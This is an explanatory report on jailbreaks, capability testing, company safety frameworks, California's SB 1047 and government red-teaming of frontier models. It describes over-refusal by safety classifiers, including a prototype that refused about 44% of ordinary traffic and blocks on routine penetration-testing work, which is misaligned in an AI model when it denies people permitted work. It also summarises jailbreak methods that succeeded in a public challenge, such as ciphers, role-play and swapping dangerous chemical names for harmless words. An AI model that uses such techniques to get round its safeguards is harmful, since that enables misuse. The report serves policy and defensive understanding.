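# Disputes between AI developers and governments over jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and the release of models

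## Jailbreaks, capabilities and how a model's risk is assessed

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies and several governments have been trying to settle how dangerous the models are and what should happen before they are released to the public. At first they relied mostly on voluntary promises and on policies that the companies wrote for themselves. Laws followed in Europe and in some American states. The disagreement became public in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, after reports that researchers had bypassed its protections. Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export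 controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Fable 5 is available again, but the argument over how much the bypass mattered continues, and it depends on a few technical ideas.

### Two questions about one model

Assessing a model's risk requires finding out what it could help a malicious user do without safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring, and how hard those safeguards are to bypass. A model that writes poor code is no threat to a bank even if its safeguards are easy to bypass, while one that could break into the bank's systems may still be reasonably safe to offer the public if almost nobody can get it to do so.

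Testers do two kinds of work. In a capability evaluation, they measure what the model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or switched off, because a refusal would hide the ability they are looking for. In red-teaming, they try, with the developer's permission, to make the model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the weak points.

DualChem, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's model-testing unit. The questions are "dual use", meaning that the same procedure could yield a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested the capability of about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. The results also bear on safeguards, because the models answered most of the questions they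 had flagged as potentially dual use.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a restaurant chain runs a customer chatbot that isn't supposed to reveal the house sauce recipe, the staff rota, supplier prices or plans for new branches. A wording that extracts only the sauce recipe is a narrow jailbreak, while one that works on all four subjects is universal. The chain would want to fix either, but the universal jailbreak is worse because anyone who has it can get all four secrets without having to find a new wording for each.

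Real cases are harder to classify, partly because people use "universal" differently. CNAS's example of a universal jailbreak, from the early days of ChatGPT, worked for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and sexual content. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses the word for a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A technique that unblocked every cyber task but nothing in biology would be universal in Anthropic's sense, while CNAS would rank it below one that worked across several domains.

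The severity of a jailbreak depends on more than its breadth. A universal jailbreak of a weak model gives an attacker many answers of little use. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic also accepts that a single output can be serious enough to demand a response even when the technique that produced it is narrow.

### Why no developer can rule jailbreaks out

Programmers write ordinary software as rules, and the software mostly follows them. A language model instead consists of a huge number of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the outputs look right. To teach a model to refuse, a developer trains it on many examples of requests to turn down and requests to answer. The model learns a boundary between the two that fits the examples reasonably well.

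No collection of examples covers everything a person might type, so the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests is approximate for requests the examples don't cover. As CNAS explains, better data can make the boundary more accurate but never exact. Some harmful requests will therefore be permitted and some innocent ones forbidden. Ordinary users run into these errors by accident, while an attacker searches for them and needs to find only one.

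In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) describes two more difficulties. People can put anything into a model and get almost anything out, so checking inputs and outputs against a policy is much harder than checking a form with fixed fields. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a model that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow. Separate filters do not solve the problem, because many of them are also AI systems trained on examples.

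This argument rests on how developers make these systems and on a long record of broken defences, but it is not a mathematical proof. Rescorla says jailbreaking may one day become hard, though not in the near future, "if ever". Anthropic says only that it suspects perfect resistance is impossible at present for any provider, and it expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for its models. The company has an interest in this view because it makes a jailbreak look less like its own failure. But Rescorla and CNAS do not sell models, and they reach much the same conclusion.

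The time and skill needed to jailbreak a model vary greatly. In results that CNAS dates to January 2026, testers spent 1,700 hours red-teaming one Anthropic defence and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. Any model can be jailbroken, so a regulator learns more by asking how much time and skill the attack takes and what the attacker gains from it.

### Layers of safeguards and what they cost

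Since every safeguard fails sometimes, developers combine several layers of them, an approach they call defence in depth. The innermost layer is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Access controls limit who may use which abilities. Developers also look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, partly after the event, and can close the accounts involved and repair the gaps they find. Anthropic says that none of Fable 5's protections is a perfect defence alone, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse.

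Three layers of safeguards that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but they probably are not. A request strange enough to fool one learned filter has a fair chance of fooling another trained on similar examples. Monitoring may therefore add more than another filter on single messages, because it can draw on weeks of an account's behaviour. However, monitoring can damage customer relations. Anthropic says it lost goodwill when it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

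The larger price is legitimate work that the safeguards stop. Cybersecurity shows this best, because a defender who wants to repair a flaw must first find it, exactly as an attacker must. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Aim to block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems | Aim to block, for now |
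| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Aim to allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The high-risk group includes requests that security professionals make in their daily work. Anthropic says it will keep blocking these requests until it has better ways to restrict them to people it can trust. It also blocks an extra band of requests out of caution, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. Because attacks are rare, the legitimate requests blocked can easily outnumber the attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly blocks one legitimate request in a hundred. It will then block about a hundred legitimate requests for every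 attack it receives.

Most of these layers no longer apply when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can run such an "open-weight" model without the filters, and Rescorla notes that versions of popular open models with the refusals removed are already in circulation. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. An attacker blocked by a company's safeguards can therefore use an open-weight model instead, though it will be somewhat weaker and the attacker will have to pay to run it.

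### Uplift, and the question of "compared with what?"

Those alternatives matter to how testers measure danger, because testers look mainly at uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help, others attempt it without, and the testers compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so testers also rely on question sets like DualChem, which are quicker but cannot show whether a person who has the right answer could carry it out in a laboratory. The official method is still unsettled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift until February 2027.

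"Without the model" also needs defining, because a person without this model still has search engines, textbooks and other models. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what those tools already make possible. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a very widely used piece of software. If an attacker had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, they would have gained a great deal. An attacker would gain nothing from the same answer to the same jailbreak today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

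Companies use different baselines to judge how much a model adds to risk. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

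The choice of baseline can determine the result of a risk assessment. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's counts everything that AI has added since 2021, including what rival models already offer. A moving baseline counts only what the newest model adds, and it seems the right one for judging whether withdrawing that model would protect anybody. Anthropic used this reasoning in the Fable 5 dispute when it argued that other public models could do what the jailbreak had revealed. But a moving baseline can rise with each release. If every company compares its model with its competitors' latest, each release may add too little to exceed a risk threshold, even as the help available to attackers keeps growing.

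### From a test result to a release decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A company's safety framework sets out its thresholds and what the company will do if a model reaches them. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine used capability thresholds, most commonly for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automating AI research itself.

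In these documents, the company generally starts with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to severe harm, and sets the threshold at the capability that would make that route possible. It then tests the model, typically during training and again before release, and tries to find everything the model can do, since a weak test would make it look safer than it is. A model that stays below the threshold can be released with the usual protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to guard the weights more closely against theft and put stronger safeguards on the public version. It must then judge whether these measures are good enough. Nine of the twelve frameworks give conditions for halting a release when they are not, and eight do so for halting development.

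OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, has two levels. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A model is "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and safeguards are then required during development. The capability evaluation determines which rule applies, and red-teaming the safeguards helps establish whether the company has satisfied it.

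Much depends on how the company interprets words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible, which matters because understanding of these risks is new and still changing. That is a fair point, as a precise number can measure the wrong thing, but vague terms are hard for an outsider to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, criticizes the frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases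 by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

### The public bodies

The US government's main civilian tester is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was in use by October 2026 and matches the federal government's decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", reported in Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Most documents from the disputes use the name CAISI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It gets $10 million a year, about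 an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government. It tests frontier models before release and red-teams their safeguards.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding, based on classified cyber tests, which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to show these models to the government early. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

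The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts the export of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States.

In the European Union, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

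## Voluntary promises and California's failed bill, 2023 to 2024

Until 2023, the company that built a model usually decided alone whether to release it. In 2019, OpenAI became the first well-known developer to hold a model back as too dangerous. Fearing misuse, it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Governments became involved after ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, brought such systems to a mass public, and at first they mostly asked developers for promises.

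### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to red-team new models before release, using both their own staff and outside experts, and to look for risks such as help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They also promised to share what they learned about risks with the government and one another, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. They set no consequence for a bad test result, so a company could arguably find a dangerous ability, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

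In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called this a landmark agreement, but the text was only a summary by the summit's chair. It did not specify which models the companies would hand over, how early, or with how much access.

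At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the most demanding promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. This tied release decisions to test results, but each company would choose its own thresholds, run its own tests and judge the results.

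### Biden's order: reports but no approval

President Joe Biden had meanwhile made part of the system compulsory. Executive Order 14110, which he signed two days before the Bletchley summit, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results.

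The duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's ability, but a developer knows it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

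The order gave officials no power to block the training or release of a model based on what a report contained.

### The dispute over early access

The Bletchley agreement soon ran into trouble. Politico reported in April 2024 that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute anything close to access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies also worried about repeating the tests for every government that asked. That concern was reasonable, since each round takes staff and time just when a company is preparing a launch, but they could have raised it before the British government announced an agreement. The two sides could disagree about whether anyone had broken a promise because the text was so loose.

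Access improved over the following months. Anthropic gave the UK institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes could report their findings to the developers but not delay a release.

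### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted to give such promises legal force. He introduced a bill in February 2024, and both houses passed it in late August after many amendments. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Anyone who adapted a covered model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost above $10 million, would count as the developer of a new covered model. Meta's largest model of that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, well below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

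The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The same thresholds applied to harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would have been a serious enough crime. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other covered models did not qualify as a source of such information, so a developer could not have defended a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's covered model gave it too. The range of information treated as already available would therefore not have grown with each new covered model.

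Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and publish a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. These incidents included critical failures of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so a serious jailbreak might well have qualified.

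The bill's shutdown requirement was nicknamed the "kill switch". Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to stop the training and shut down the model and every derivative under its control. It would also have had to describe when it would do so and consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer did not control them. The bill did not give any agency a way to shut down models directly, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

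Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue developers for failing to test or protect their models. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, that meant up to $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also claim damages. A developer's liability for a catastrophe would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers.

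### What the companies and supporters argued

Both sides cited the voluntary promises. OpenAI (2024) listed the White House commitments, Bletchley, Seoul and Biden's order in its letter to Wiener as signs that the federal government was already dealing with the matter. A day later two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI had already agreed to most of what the bill required. In their view, the main change was that a company would have to show that it kept its promises and be held accountable if it did not. That somewhat understates the change, since the promises had not included compulsory annual audits or financial penalties. But it explains why OpenAI's support for the bill's aims did not satisfy its former staff.

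OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate. Judging whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon takes expertise, some of it secret, that federal agencies hold. OpenAI feared that states would compete with those agencies for the few specialists available, and that companies would face different rules in each state. The bill partly addressed these concerns by requiring California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of the US AI Safety Institute. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The letter does object to state regulation as such and hardly discusses what the bill would have required developers to do.

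OpenAI also warned that companies and engineers would leave California. But the bill applied to developers doing business in the state wherever they were based, so a company that moved its head office would still have been covered unless it stopped offering its models to Californians.

Meta objected to the bill's content. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, who wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill called for. Meta had a point, and the official method for measuring uplift is still unsettled more than two years later. But Meta had promised at the White House to test its models for dangerous abilities, so it evidently thought some useful testing was possible. Its letter was also written in June, about an earlier version of the bill that required "reasonable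 assurance" against unreasonable risk. The final text required "reasonable care", which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes as probably less rigorous but much better established in law.

The bill posed a harder problem for companies that publish their weights. Meta, quoted in GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, complained of "disproportionate obligations" on developers for what other people did with their models. Even the final version required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, and it counted removing a model's safeguards as a modification. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a developer whose model was safe only because of its refusals would have struggled to justify publishing the weights. Wiener correctly said that the bill did not ban open models, but it could have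 had much the same effect on a sufficiently dangerous one.

Anthropic took a position between OpenAI's and the sponsors'. In July it had offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it, asking above all that the state not dictate safety practices and enforce them before any harm had occurred. The Legislature adopted many of its suggestions and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety protocols, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It argued that liability would give companies a reason to write protocols that worked, while leaving the details to them. It remained uneasy about the audit rules and injunctions before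 any harm.

Anthropic later became more critical of the bill. When it endorsed the narrower SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort. This criticism is in tension with its August 2024 letter, which had called the protocols flexible and the burden feasible.

Supporters thought the bill was modest. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum", noting that it created no licensing system and let companies assess their own risks. They particularly stressed its protection for employees who reported dangers. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The dispute did not follow party lines, since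 critics in Congress included California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi.

### The veto, and whether size is a poor guide to risk

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but objected to the bill's design. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

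A model's size does not always match its danger. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold for biological models, but SB 1047 had nothing similar. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek provided further evidence with two general-purpose models that the bill would not have covered. The final training run for V3, released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek put the run's cost at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3 and which came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

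The $100 million floor would have made this worse over time. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the law would no longer have covered the resulting model, however capable it was. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the Legislature could have lowered the floor.

The objection is less convincing as a reason for the veto, because the bill used size to determine which developers had to run tests, not to measure danger. The ban on release depended on the risk that remained after testing and safeguards. A law that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would need somebody to test all the others first. The version of March 2024, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), had also covered models of similar performance.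 That would have covered more of the efficient models, but a developer could not always have known before training whether its model would qualify. By June the clause had been removed and the dollar floor was in place.

The obvious way to address worries about small models is to cover more of them, but Newsom also thought the bill covered too many harmless uses. Judging a system by where it is used works well when the system does one job, such as screening loan applications, but less well for a general-purpose model, because a jailbreak can turn a customer-service chatbot to purposes its owner never intended. Newsom evidently came to accept some use of model size as a criterion, since SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold as the failed bill.

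Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto left companies facing no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Biden's order was still in force and its reporting requirement was binding, but that requirement did not restrict what companies could release.

### What became of the arrangements

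President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he took office on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule for regular reports. The revocation removed the main compulsory part of the federal framework that OpenAI had cited against SB 1047 in its letter five months earlier. Congress had passed nothing to replace the order.

The testing agreements outlasted the order because they were a kind of contract between the institute and the companies, and the British institute kept its own arrangements. The White House commitments were to last until regulation covering much the same issues came into force. No comprehensive federal law did, so the commitments never formally lapsed, but the administration that had obtained them had left office.

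The Seoul promise had the most visible effect, because it committed the whole industry to publishing safety frameworks, which only a few companies had done before. But METR counted only twelve frameworks, so not even all sixteen original signatories had published one. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks were too high proved even weaker, as the leading developers later backed away from pausing unilaterally.

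## Company thresholds and government testers in 2025

At first Anthropic and OpenAI justified releases under their safety frameworks mainly by saying that their models were not capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer be sure of this for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent in July. Both companies now also relied on their safeguards to justify releases, so it mattered much more how well the safeguards worked and who had checked them.

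### Acting without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The company must then apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold not to need them, although the model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons.

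Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also reported that some outside red-teamers had found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections. It applied them at launch, continued testing, and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

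Anthropic described this as a precaution, which its policy allowed. But it also explained that the policy requires stronger protections whenever the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. On that reading, Anthropic had to finish its tests before it could release Opus 4 with only the old protections. The developer must show that a model is safe enough for ordinary protections, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

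ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for the user, was the first product that OpenAI had rated "High" for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the "High" threshold and each new one was a little better, so small improvements could take a model over it without any single step looking decisive.

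The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other specialists thought the agent could reduce days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

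OpenAI then ran an uplift trial with people who had studied science or engineering but not biology. They took one-hour quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison, with and without the agent. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on anthrax it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so the results make a large effect unlikely but can't exclude a modest one. The novices also appear to have used a version of the agent with its safeguards on, so the low scores may reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge in the model.

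Tests like these rarely settle the question before a release, so the standard of proof matters. Proving conclusively that a model helps novices build a weapon would require something close to having them build one. Safer substitutes, such as laboratory trials with harmless organisms, take a long time, and these companies were releasing new models every few months. A rule that required proof would usually take effect too late. Leaving out a needed protection is also a worse mistake than adding an unnecessary one, because it could contribute to many deaths rather than just inconveniencing some biologists and using extra computing power. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as "High" without waiting for definitive evidence.

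Later evidence made this caution look reasonable. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. For example, if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, slightly more than half of the AI group would have. Someone who can write a feasible plan may not be able to carry it out, but the institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

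As models improve, the "could not rule it out" standard soon applies to almost all of them. By August 2026 OpenAI was treating an update to its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. Once most new models have the same rating, officials can no longer use it to identify which ones deserve the most concern. Companies could also accept this standard relatively easily in 2025, because it led to extra safeguards and both models still went on sale. If a government withdrew every model whose developer could not rule out danger, few frontier models would remain available.

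### The Constitutional Classifiers study

Both companies concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks. Making a biological weapon is a long process with many steps at which an amateur is likely to fail, so an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly, probably over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore did not design its ASL-3 protections to stop narrow jailbreaks or to hide single well-known facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. At first, its new classifiers covered only biological weapons.

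A few months earlier, Anthropic had published a study of these safety classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of written rules that allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Researchers had a language model use the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless requests and answers. They varied these examples by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreak tricks, then trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, predicts whether the whole answer will be harmful, and can cut it off partway.

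Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype against human attackers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody succeeded on all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no attacker got more than six answers.

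One entry had looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the classifier had caught the harmful answers, but a programming error in the software around it had let the system keep sending text for up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

The prototype's much larger problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service. The researchers built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that 86% of these attacks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

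People spent 3,000 hours attacking a version of the system that was too strict to sell. The version that a company could sell, which refused hardly any extra requests, had faced only automated attacks, so the two results can't be combined.

A public challenge in February 2025 partly filled this gap. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model with the new classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words such as "water".

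Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test it in the laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have watched for suspicious accounts and fixed the gaps. Both points are fair, but real attackers have more than a week. They can also keep a successful method secret, so the company may not know there is a gap to fix.

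The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that only universal jailbreaks counted as success. He thought a method that worked on some of the questions would already show worrying gaps. The first test had revealed such gaps, since more than 30 of its 113 entries contained answers to the easiest question with at least half the usual detail.

Sharma and colleagues responded with an argument based on the number of steps in making a weapon. Their most successful attacker got six detailed answers out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer and needs ten in a row, the chance of success is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The researchers offered this kind of calculation only as an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere. The reasoning suits biological weapons better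 than hacking, where a single answer that reveals a serious flaw may be enough.

These results are now out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor to the system that the British and American government institutes had helped to red-team. Attackers also improved, and by spring 2026 British testers could again break some leading models' safeguards within hours.

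### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, which unlike the developers has no product to defend, had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. In its December report, it said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, its testers could reliably get forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

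Some safeguards had nevertheless become harder to break. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a method that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The UK government presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

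The arithmetic is right, but it compares two unnamed systems in the area that companies defend best. The institute's testers found much less progress elsewhere. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. A model's resistance seemed to depend mainly on how much effort its developer had put into protecting it.

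Seven hours is also less than one long working day. The institute thought a novice would need far longer, but could use a jailbreak that an expert had already found and published. It saw delay as the main benefit of strong safeguards. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so people will eventually be able to get that ability from a model with weak safeguards or none. Until then, strong safeguards give governments and companies time to prepare.

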